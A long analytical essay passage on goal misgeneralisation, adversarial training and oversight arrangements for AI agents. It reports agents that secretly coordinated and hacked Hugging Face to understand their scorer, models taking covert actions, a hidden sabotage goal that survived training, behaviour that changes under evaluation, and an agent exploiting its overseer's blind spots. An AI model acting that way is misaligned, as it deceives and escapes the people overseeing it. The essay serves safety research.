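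The short-episode agent had earned points for apples but never for picking up a shield, so its training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. It learned something between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Whether its behaviour was "consistent with some other goal" is therefore partly a matter of degree.

The language-model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which a computer requests each unknown value from the user and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it made a pointless request when there were none. When the user requested the value of 6 + 2, Gopher requested the value of 6, then correctly answered 8 after the user supplied it. The prompt had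 explicitly described a computer that gives the answer when all the values are known.

Gopher's developers had trained it to predict text. After ten examples that all contain questions, another question may be a good prediction, in which case the model's behaviour is consistent with its base objective. Shah and colleagues in effect treat the ten examples as the training data. The behaviour is a failure because the people who wrote the prompt wanted something else.

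### Why Shah's paper refers to intended goals

Shah and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring function s they actually use, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in its score. A mismatch between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues can refer to "the intended goal (given by scoring function s)" because they assume that s is right.

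Shah and colleagues discuss a case where training may have rewarded the bad behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in fine-tuning and had learned to give an informative answer to everything. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If those raters would have preferred the advice on stealing, then the model was doing what its training rewarded, and Shah and colleagues would not call it goal misgeneralisation, even though the advice would be just as bad. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was unclear.

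Shah wants systems to behave acceptably, but his own paper defines failure by intended goals. This is most likely because the paper describes one cause of failure, while acceptability is a standard for the finished system. An agent with an unintended goal might do something terrible or might only waste time, and the paper presents such goals as a mechanism that could lead to catastrophe. The researchers also need a score they can trust if they are to blame generalisation rather than the reward. They come closer to Shah's standard when they discuss remedies. They grant that complete robustness may be impossible, but they expect the worst failures to come from models that actively trick people, and propose techniques aimed at those.

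### Later definitions and measurements

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) stated the idea earlier for large models. It illustrates why greater skill doesn't correct a wrong goal. If an agent plans with a biased model of reward, predicting the effects of its actions more accurately may only help it pursue that goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which is mainly about a training method, uses the designer's intended goal as the standard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) returns to the training objective, which it calls U. It proves that if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially different objective Ũ, training may produce an agent that optimises Ũ in new situations. This result generalises what happened in CoinRun.

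For language-model agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Its main example is fine-tuning that rewards answers for looking correct. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that would usually be a flaw in the score rather than in how the model generalises. The survey also considers training that scores each step of a model's reasoning, but notes that most of the evidence for this method comes from mathematics, and the evidence doesn't show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

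| Work | What it measures behaviour against | How the agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Training reward | Acts like an agent with a different goal |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Score, taken to express the designers' intention | Could do the intended task but pursues another |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Designers' intention | Competently advances a different high-level goal |
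| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Designers' intention | Learns a goal that looks right until deployment |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Designers' intention | Behaves as if pursuing a proxy |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Training objective | Keeps its capabilities but pursues a new goal |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Designers' intention | Meets the objective in training and pursues another in use |

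None of these definitions sets a threshold for harm. Measuring goals in language-model agents is a separate problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent reaches its goal and how far its choices differ from those of an optimal policy. The researchers also reflected, rotated or transposed the agent's environment, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which should make the task harder. In a comparison of 300 pairs, they found no significant change in success or accuracy (p-values between 0.18 and 0.95).

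That is mildly reassuring about the agent's skills, but these changes don't separate a proxy from the goal the way moving a coin does. Like success rates in CoinRun, these scores can't show that the agent has the wrong goal without a second hypothesis, such as "it wants the gem".

### What would change if acceptability were the criterion

Most of the laboratory failures would no longer count as failures, because they do little or no harm. A mouse that runs to an empty corner harms nobody, and neither does an agent that hoards keys or shields. Gopher's user loses only a few seconds.

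Even a very low score need not mean harm. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The researchers then paired it with a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see its reward falling. It used its skills for the wrong end, but this harmed nothing beyond its score.

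An acceptability criterion could also separate results that these papers group together. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it usually cleared the whole area and then earned almost nothing for a long time. In the main experiment, trees still grew back very slowly when none were left, so the forest recovered and the agent eventually learned to chop sustainably. In a second version, they didn't grow back at all, so the loss was permanent. The agent makes the same mistake in both versions, but a standard based on irreversible harm would rate the second as much more serious.

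Other cases would become failures. If helping thieves counts as unacceptable, InstructGPT's advice on theft would be a failure whatever the raters had preferred. A capable chemical-plant controller that became confused by an unfamiliar reading and caused an explosion would also fail. Every definition in the table excludes this case because the controller was not competently pursuing another goal.

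A defender of the experiments could reply that researchers deliberately choose harmless games as stand-ins for settings where a wrong goal would be dangerous. That is fair, since researchers shouldn't have to cause a disaster to study one, but the games don't test the assumption that a wrong goal would lead to serious harm. Shah and colleagues use hypothetical stories to describe how it could. In one, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic keeps arranging meals in restaurants, and it lies to its user about vaccines to get her to go.

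Experimenters could test part of this step by recording harm separately from reward. They might add a bystander to some test levels, as in the invented CoinRun example, and count how often agents with the wrong goal run into the bystander.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI systems, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the safety group Redwood Research.

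The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automated system that would grade the agents, rather than by stealing answers. The evaluation's instructions allowed only one route to a solution for each task, and that route could not work on an estimated 30–40% of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing grade anyway.

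The agents' behaviour was unacceptable by any sensible standard. They broke into another company's systems, which was well outside the task they had permission to do. According to Redwood Research, they realised that this was out of scope and unethical, so it wasn't an honest mistake. It is debatable whether it was a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, where a single occurrence is too many.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its relation to the base objective is unclear. If training rewarded any run that the scorer passed, including runs that had cheated, agents trying to fool the scorer would be pursuing their base objective rather faithfully. Under Hubinger's scheme, that would be a failure of outer alignment, and the agents might even be objective robust. If training instead reliably caught cheating and rewarded only honest solutions, an agent that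 came to care about the grade itself would have the wrong objective, and objective robustness would have failed.

A flawed reward doesn't rule out bad generalisation, so both may have happened. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, where a system interferes with how it gets its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. It is also unclear whether the agents were far off distribution, because OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training from May.

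The formal definitions don't settle whether the agents with impossible tasks misgeneralised their goal. Shah and colleagues require the model to be capable of the intended goal, so the classification depends on how one words that goal. If it was "solve the task by the permitted route", the agents could not have achieved it and so cannot have misgeneralised it. If it was "try the permitted route, and stop if it fails", they very probably could have achieved it, and their conduct may qualify as misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward, which is uninformative on a task where an honest agent would get no reward either.

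A single behavioural objective is also hard to identify. The objective "get a passing grade" explains much of what the agents did, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although many of these believed they had already spoiled their chances. The investigators describe a general inclination to help peers, and one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Langosco and colleagues had warned that their comparison of agents and devices doesn't naturally fit multi-agent systems, and this system had hundreds of agents.

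The way the investigators worked is another reason for some caution about motives. They had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. A better account of motives would help, but classifying the incident under Hubinger's definition would also require knowing how OpenAI's training had scored runs that cheated.

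## What adversarial training achieves under each definition

Adversarial training means searching for situations in which an agent fails and training it on them. It can help under either definition of objective robustness, although using it to make the agent's goal match the base objective requires someone who can score that objective in the situations the search finds. Demski thought it made sense as part of Shah's approach once objective robustness meant "generalizes acceptably", which suggests a narrower use.

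### An adversary that plays the environment

In 2016 Christiano described adversarial training as a game between an agent and an adversary. The adversary plays the part of the environment, so it chooses what the agent observes, and the agent responds as it would in use. Together they produce a transcript, and a judge rules on whether it is catastrophic. The adversary wins if it is. Before each real episode, the procedure runs as follows:

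1. The agent and the adversary play one game.
2. If the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. The count of games goes back to zero.
3. If the adversary loses, the transcript goes into the adversary's training data with a reward of −1, and they play again.
4. Once the adversary has lost N games in a row, the agent moves on to the real episode.

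Ordinary rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the agent gets a lower reward for a catastrophe than for doing its job as badly as possible. The adversary also learns, so it should get better at finding the agent's remaining weaknesses. Christiano hoped that if a good enough adversary could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment could not cause one either.

With unlimited computing power, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, penalise any catastrophic transcript, and repeat until none was left. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent is a competent learner. The agent learns to avoid catastrophes from each one it causes, so their number is at most the time it needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

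This is infeasible because the number of possible environments to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an environment can show the agent any of ten things at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of observations to check. A trained adversary replaces the full search with informed guesses about where the failures are.

Christiano did not think adversarial training could work on its own. In 2018 he gave a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. If so, a search lasting about a year would find about 25 failures, and a search a thousand times as long would find only ten more. The combined running time of thousands of deployed copies of a system would soon exceed that, so the system would meet failures that the adversary had not found.

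### Describing a situation instead of producing it

An adversary cannot write out every detail of a future that nobody can predict, and some failure conditions are much easier to recognise than to produce. Christiano therefore proposes asking the adversary only for a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, an idea Hubinger develops in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In CoinRun, the adversary could write "a level with a person on the path" without specifying the rest of the image. An overseer then estimates whether the agent would behave unacceptably in such a situation, and training penalises the agent based on that estimate.

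Christiano wanted the adversary to easily find a description on which the agent fails, if one exists, while keeping it feasible for the agent never to fail on any description. Broader descriptions help the adversary but make the agent's task harder. A description like "an input that contains X" is fair, but "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" is unfair because it includes the failure itself, so no agent could pass.

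Hubinger would rather weight descriptions by how likely they are to apply than ban the unfair ones. Let α be a description and x a situation the agent meets in use. The adversary looks for the α that maximises

P(α is true of x) × P(the agent behaves unacceptably in x, given that α is true of x).

This product is the probability that the description applies and the agent behaves unacceptably, so it cannot exceed the agent's total probability of behaving unacceptably. If one level in 1,000 has a person on the path and the agent hits that person half the time, the product is 1 in 2,000. A far-fetched description scores low because it rarely applies.

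If α is true in exactly the situations where the agent misbehaves, the product equals the total probability of failure. But Hubinger himself points out that the adversary could then submit "a situation in which the agent misbehaves", leaving whoever estimates the probabilities to work out how likely misbehaviour is without the adversary's help.

To make those estimates, the overseer has to know what the agent would do in situations that nobody can present to it, which requires examining its internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the method is unlikely to succeed without good enough tools for this. He wants the overseer to distrust any agent it does not understand, so the adversary only has to raise a reasonable doubt. The hardest condition to meet is that there must be a capable agent the overseer can understand well enough to approve. Relaxed adversarial training can therefore aim at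 acceptable behaviour, as Shah wants, but it cannot rely on observing behaviour alone.

### Correcting the behaviour or correcting the goal

There are good reasons to believe Demski's claim. The judge in Christiano's game only has to recognise a catastrophe, and doesn't need to know what the agent should have done or which goal is right. The invented CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level and knocks over anyone in its way. An adversary puts people on the path, the judge objects, and after training the agent stops for people but still ignores the coin. It now generalises acceptably, though its goal is no closer to getting the coin.

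The weaker definition also makes it easier to recognise partial progress. An agent that does something terrible in one in a million new situations is better than one that does so in one in a thousand, whatever their objectives. This improvement doesn't count as progress under Hubinger's definition if both agents have the wrong objective.

But suppose the adversary moves the coin instead of adding people. The agent runs to the wall and earns nothing, and training adjusts it. After enough of these levels, only agents that go for the coin do well. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly had much the same effect without any adversary. Training on such levels brings the agent's goal closer to the base objective, as Hubinger's definition requires.

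The two uses need different information about the new cases. Labelling a behaviour catastrophic rules out that kind of behaviour but leaves many goals possible, including running to the wall. A score from the base objective can show which of two goals the designers meant, but only if the score is correct. Correct scores are easy to ensure in CoinRun but not with a learned reward model, and an adversary is likely to seek out the strange situations where such a model is wrong.

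Even the judge's rulings affect the base objective, because giving a catastrophic transcript a reward of −1 makes avoiding catastrophes part of what the agent is trained to do. Hubinger could therefore count some of the benefit as better outer alignment, since the reward now accounts for people as well as coins.

Each round also enlarges the training distribution, which leaves fewer unfamiliar situations in which the agent has to generalise. For example, a level with a person on the path is off-distribution until the adversary finds it, and then becomes an ordinary training case. Under Shah's approach, however, the base objective must be right throughout the training distribution, so designers have to get it right for the odd cases that the adversary adds.

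### Searching for regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests whether an adversary can correct the goal. The adversary chooses the levels an agent trains on, and it looks for levels where the agent has high regret. For a policy π on a level θ, regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score under the true goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that runs past a coin within its reach has high regret, but an agent on an impossible level has none. An adversary that looked only for low scores might fill the training data with impossible levels.

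A level is "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can fall more than some amount C short of the best score for the true goal. On non-distinguishing levels, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal, so training on them does not push the agent away from the proxy. Let α now be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Scores run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so assume that it produces a policy within ε of the best average score.

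Ordinary training can then fail whenever α ≤ ε. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training may produce this agent even though it loses more than βC in use. For example, if α and ε are both 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, an agent could come within 0.01 of the best training score and lose more than 0.5 in use. This argument does not establish how likely training is to produce such an agent, which depends on inductive bias.

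Now suppose training minimises regret on the worst mixture of levels that the adversary can choose. The agent can see which level it is on, so some policy has no regret on any level. If training finds a policy with regret of at most ε on the worst mixture, that policy also has regret of at most ε on any mixture it meets in use, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels.

The guarantee is also about scores, so it protects against a disaster only as far as the reward penalises one. The controller that blows up its chemical plant in the final hour would satisfy the theorem for any ε above 0.0001.

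The researchers tested the idea with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one environment, the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training, and in another it was usually on a dish. In a third, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

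The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with training under two adversaries. One kept a stock of the drawn levels with the highest regret and trained the agent on those. The other also made random edits to the levels in its stock. Each adversary estimated regret either from the agent's best score so far on a level or from the best possible score, which they could calculate exactly for these small mazes.

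With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key environments until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training with either adversary prevented it in the corner environment at 1%, and some versions did so at even lower shares. The editing adversary with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero.

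If no distinguishing levels came up and edits could not create any, the adversary had none to use. When edits could create them, the editing adversary prevented the failure even when training started with none. But when it estimated regret from the agent's best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key environment. The agent rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so its best score understated what was achievable and the regret estimate was too low.

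The study is good evidence that adversarial training can achieve objective robustness under the alignment definition, at least in small mazes with a reliable reward. The researchers assume the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in rare cases.

An adversary that searches for regret may also miss harm, which Shah cares about most. In the invented CoinRun test, the agent that runs to the end misses the coin on ten levels and knocks someone over on one of them. Its regret is one coin on each of the ten, so the level with the person scores no worse than the other nine. The agent that stops for people has the same regret. Only a search for harm would favour that level over the others.

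### Searching for harm

Ziegler and colleagues ran a search of that kind in 2022, mostly with human adversaries. In their system, one language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and another model, the classifier, rejected the sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury to a character. They counted an injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

A baseline classifier was trained on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, then attacked in three rounds and retrained after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious excerpts that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these excerpts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the score it gave.

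The average time a contractor needed to find a new failure roughly doubled. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

This improvement would not have shown up in an ordinary test, since every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a fresh set of about 100,000. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier. When members of the team attacked the classifiers with the same tool, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had.

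In this task, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters considered the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator could propose another sentence after each rejection. This fits Christiano's condition that requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a problem much harder. A system that controls a car or a chemical plant may have fewer harmless alternatives to choose from.

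These results support Demski's claim in that the classifier let fewer injuries through under attack, and showing this did not require knowing what the classifier was pursuing. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the classifier's base objective was to match people's labels for injuries, so the two definitions require nearly the same thing here. The researchers also thought that many failures were due to the limited ability of a fairly small model, which would make them failures of capability robustness.

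Users can still find many failures even when each one takes twice as long to find. If they spent a million minutes attacking the system without the tool and did as well as the contractors, they would find about 23,000 failures instead of 50,000.

### When a search finds nothing

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post pointed out that the adversary has to find every way an agent could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. An adversary given enough information might find them all, but the commenter saw no way for developers to know that it had.

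Earlier defences give reason for this caution. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, review a decade of attempts to protect neural networks against manipulated inputs. Later tests broke most of the heuristic defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defence was published. They argue that language models are even harder to test, because automatic attacks on them are weaker than human ones and so make the models look more robust than they are. Raters may also disagree about what counts as harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges are often only slightly better than chance. When a search finds no failures, the reason may therefore be a weak adversary or an unreliable judge.

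Shah's plan to retrain regularly makes this less of a problem, since each search has to cover only the next N steps. But an agent that can cause irreversible harm within those steps needs a better search before it starts acting.

Christiano had another reason for hope about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something bad. Training makes a model intelligent by exercising it on the training data, so any part clever enough to cause a malign failure must already be doing something during training. Researchers might therefore find warning signs in how the model handles ordinary cases, without producing the rare case that triggers the failure. He warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. It also doesn't cover failures that aren't malign, such as a controller misreading a gauge.

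A mathematical proof that no bad input exists would be better than any search. But researchers rarely have the precise specification of bad behaviour that a proof requires, and the commenter expected the proof to take far more computation than training. Christiano answered that the extra computation might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. This favours the acceptable generalisation definition, because "never run into a person" is probably easier to satisfy, and so to prove, than "pursue the base objective everywhere".

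### Training against scheming

More recent work on language models tests whether training against some kinds of bad behaviour carries over to others. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) report on a joint project. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

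Researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. One principle forbids covert action, and another requires the model to refuse and alert people if it can't follow the principles. The models trained in a narrow set of environments that gave them an incentive to break rules secretly. This is closer to a single round of adversarial training than to Christiano's loop, in which an adversary keeps searching for whatever the agent still gets wrong. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training environments and covered other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage.

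| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell sharply, even in situations well beyond those the models trained on. The chat results are less impressive, but OpenAI measured deception differently there and says the figures are not directly comparable.

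The models' awareness of being tested makes these results harder to interpret. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove the thought that it was in a test, it took more covert actions, and it took fewer when they added that thought. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognise an evaluation.

The rise in explicit mentions of being tested probably can't account for most of the fall in covert actions. For o3, mentions rose by only about two percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than twelve. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Awareness can also grow without any safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, explicit mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

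This is a particular problem for adversarial training because its test cases are usually artificial. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the underlying difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers need a system to reject catastrophic options but can't safely offer it real ones. If the system can recognise that an option is simulated, rejecting it is only weak evidence that the system would reject a real one.

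In one of the project's experiments, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it followed the principles consistently in most tests, but further attacks by the researchers still found cases where it broke them to pursue the hidden goal. The model's behaviour had improved a great deal, but the hidden goal seems to have survived at least in part, so the model had not met Hubinger's definition. Christiano's loop would use the cases found by these attacks as training data for the next round.

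The benefit also shrank slightly after further training on skills such as coding. The rate of covert actions by o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below its original rate. Shah's plan of repeating the process would help, as long as the tests could still detect the increase.

### Learning to appear acceptable

Penalising the failures that a judge can see may also teach a model to hide them. OpenAI acknowledges that training may remove scheming or just make a model better at hiding it, and that both outcomes look the same from the outside. The written principles were meant to give the models better reasons for behaving well, but the test results can't show whether the models adopted those reasons.

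When a commenter raised the same objection to using an acceptability test in training, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns. He replied that the test, like his basic oversight condition, only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Developers would then face ordinary overfitting, where a model exploits quirks in the test, rather than a model trying to trick them. His reply depends on developers starting early enough, but the anti-scheming researchers were working with models that already took covert actions.

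There is now some evidence that a model's apparent honesty can depend on what it thinks will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task.

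The researchers compared early and late versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither version had received safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how anti-scheming training affects this tendency. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward and not its preferences.

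Counterexamples have serious difficulty correcting the goal "do what the grader rewards". An adversary can separate "reach the wall" from "get the coin" by moving the coin, because the two goals then lead to different rewards. It can't do the same for "do what the grader rewards", because every new training case comes with a grader. If the grader is right, a model with this goal gets full reward and has no regret. If the grader is wrong, the model gets more reward than one that pursues the true goal. The minimax-regret guarantee would still hold on cases where the grader scores the true goal correctly, but it wouldn't cover situations where nobody is grading.

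The acceptable generalisation definition has the same problem, since "all situations" includes those the judge never sees. It lets developers respond to a failure without knowing which goal caused it, but that also makes it tempting to train away each visible failure and move on. Christiano warned against doing this with failures that researchers discover by looking inside a model, because repeated training might remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that unless developers had great confidence in their methods, they should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

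## What checks and balances achieve under each definition

Adversarial training changes the agent. Checks and balances can leave it as it is and restrict which of its actions take effect. Shah suggested three arrangements in his exchange with Demski:

- An ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task, acts only when all of them agree.
- An actor chooses actions, and an overseer can veto any of them.
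- Several actors oversee one another, and each can veto the others' actions.

Agreement is the hardest condition to meet, because every member has to independently choose the same action. A model with a veto only has to find nothing wrong with another model's chosen action, which helps when a task has many harmless solutions. Giving every member a veto lets one good member prevent a disaster it recognises, but it also lets one bad member stop the system from doing anything useful.

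None of these arrangements corrects any member's goal. Agent B in the invented CoinRun test runs to the end of the level and ignores both coins and people. If an overseer vetoes any move into a person, B still pursues the end of the level, so by Hubinger's definition it is no more objective robust than before. If the standard is acceptable behaviour, the veto alone counts as a success, because nobody gets hurt and doing nothing is usually acceptable.

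One could try to rescue the alignment definition by counting B and its overseer as a single agent. This helps less than it seems to. The pair now behaves like agent C, which stops for people but misses every coin that has moved, and C didn't satisfy Hubinger's definition either. A veto removes bad actions without supplying the right ones. An overseer that replaced B's moves with moves towards the coin could give the pair an objective aligned with the reward, though B's own objective would stay the same. (Developers can also train the actor on the vetoes, which then work much like the judge's rulings in adversarial training.)

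### Whether to assess the model or the system

Demski's edited definition applies to a behavioural objective, while Koch and Langosco's account of Shah's approach applies to a model. A veto doesn't fit either definition very well because it changes only what the combined system does.

The whole system seems the right thing to assess when deciding on a release, because an action that the overseer blocks affects nobody. But a developer may later put the same actor into another product without the overseer, and the system's clean record would not reveal the risk. It is also easy to change what counts as part of the system. If it includes the people watching a model, almost any model passes as long as someone is ready to stop it.

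A verdict on a system should therefore state what the system includes and what it depends on. Developers should also record blocked attempts, because these are evidence about the actor that the system's record does not show. Hubinger's definition is still useful for assessing the actor, since an actor's goal matters most when the checks fail. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training concerns the model and the other two concern the system around it, so such a safety case would assess both.

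### Overseers that block actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested an actor with an overseer on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn each game without a single catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose three outcomes to stand in for one: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

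For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with an overseer caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties without blocking made catastrophes rarer but did not eliminate them.

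The Pong results show that a system can behave acceptably even when its actor does not. After the agent had mastered the game, it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, apparently because it kept forgetting what the penalty had taught it. Saunders and colleagues also applied the Blocker to an agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone because they had previously rewarded it for entering. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and that agent mastered Pong too.

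The overseer was less successful in Road Runner, where it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no overseer, presumably because the Blocker's training data included too few examples of that position. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

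*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that this problem is general, because an overseer is itself a trained model and the system it oversees may learn to exploit it. Even a highly skilled overseer may still be vulnerable. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

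The risk is highest when the overseer's verdicts also train the actor, as they did in Road Runner, where millions of frames of trial and error amounted to a search for the Blocker's blind spots. Developers can reduce the risk by finishing the actor's training before they add the overseer, so that the actor cannot practise against it. An actor that understands its situation and has long-term aims might still try to get past the overseer, but it would have little information and few attempts.

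Training an overseer also takes a lot of human time. In Pong, a person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes therefore took

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds,

or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. So a well-behaved actor makes it harder to train its overseer. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that actively look for catastrophes, which would supply examples faster.

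Another risk of mutual vetoes is that the members cooperate. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident cooperated, but nobody had asked them to oversee one another, so the incident doesn't test Shah's proposal. It is still a reason not to assume that copies of a model will object to one another's plans.

### Asking for help

An actor can also request help when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in a random place. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It chose its own actions unless some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, in which case the mentor chose the next action.

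Five of these measures used the agent's confidence in its own choice of action. All five got the agent more coins than it collected alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it reached the coin. A program that detects unusual observations did better.

None of these methods beat asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did clearly better than one that relied on its confidence, and about as well as one with the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring help early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake. If so, the agent benefited mostly from having a mentor who knew about coins, and little from noticing that anything was unfamiliar.

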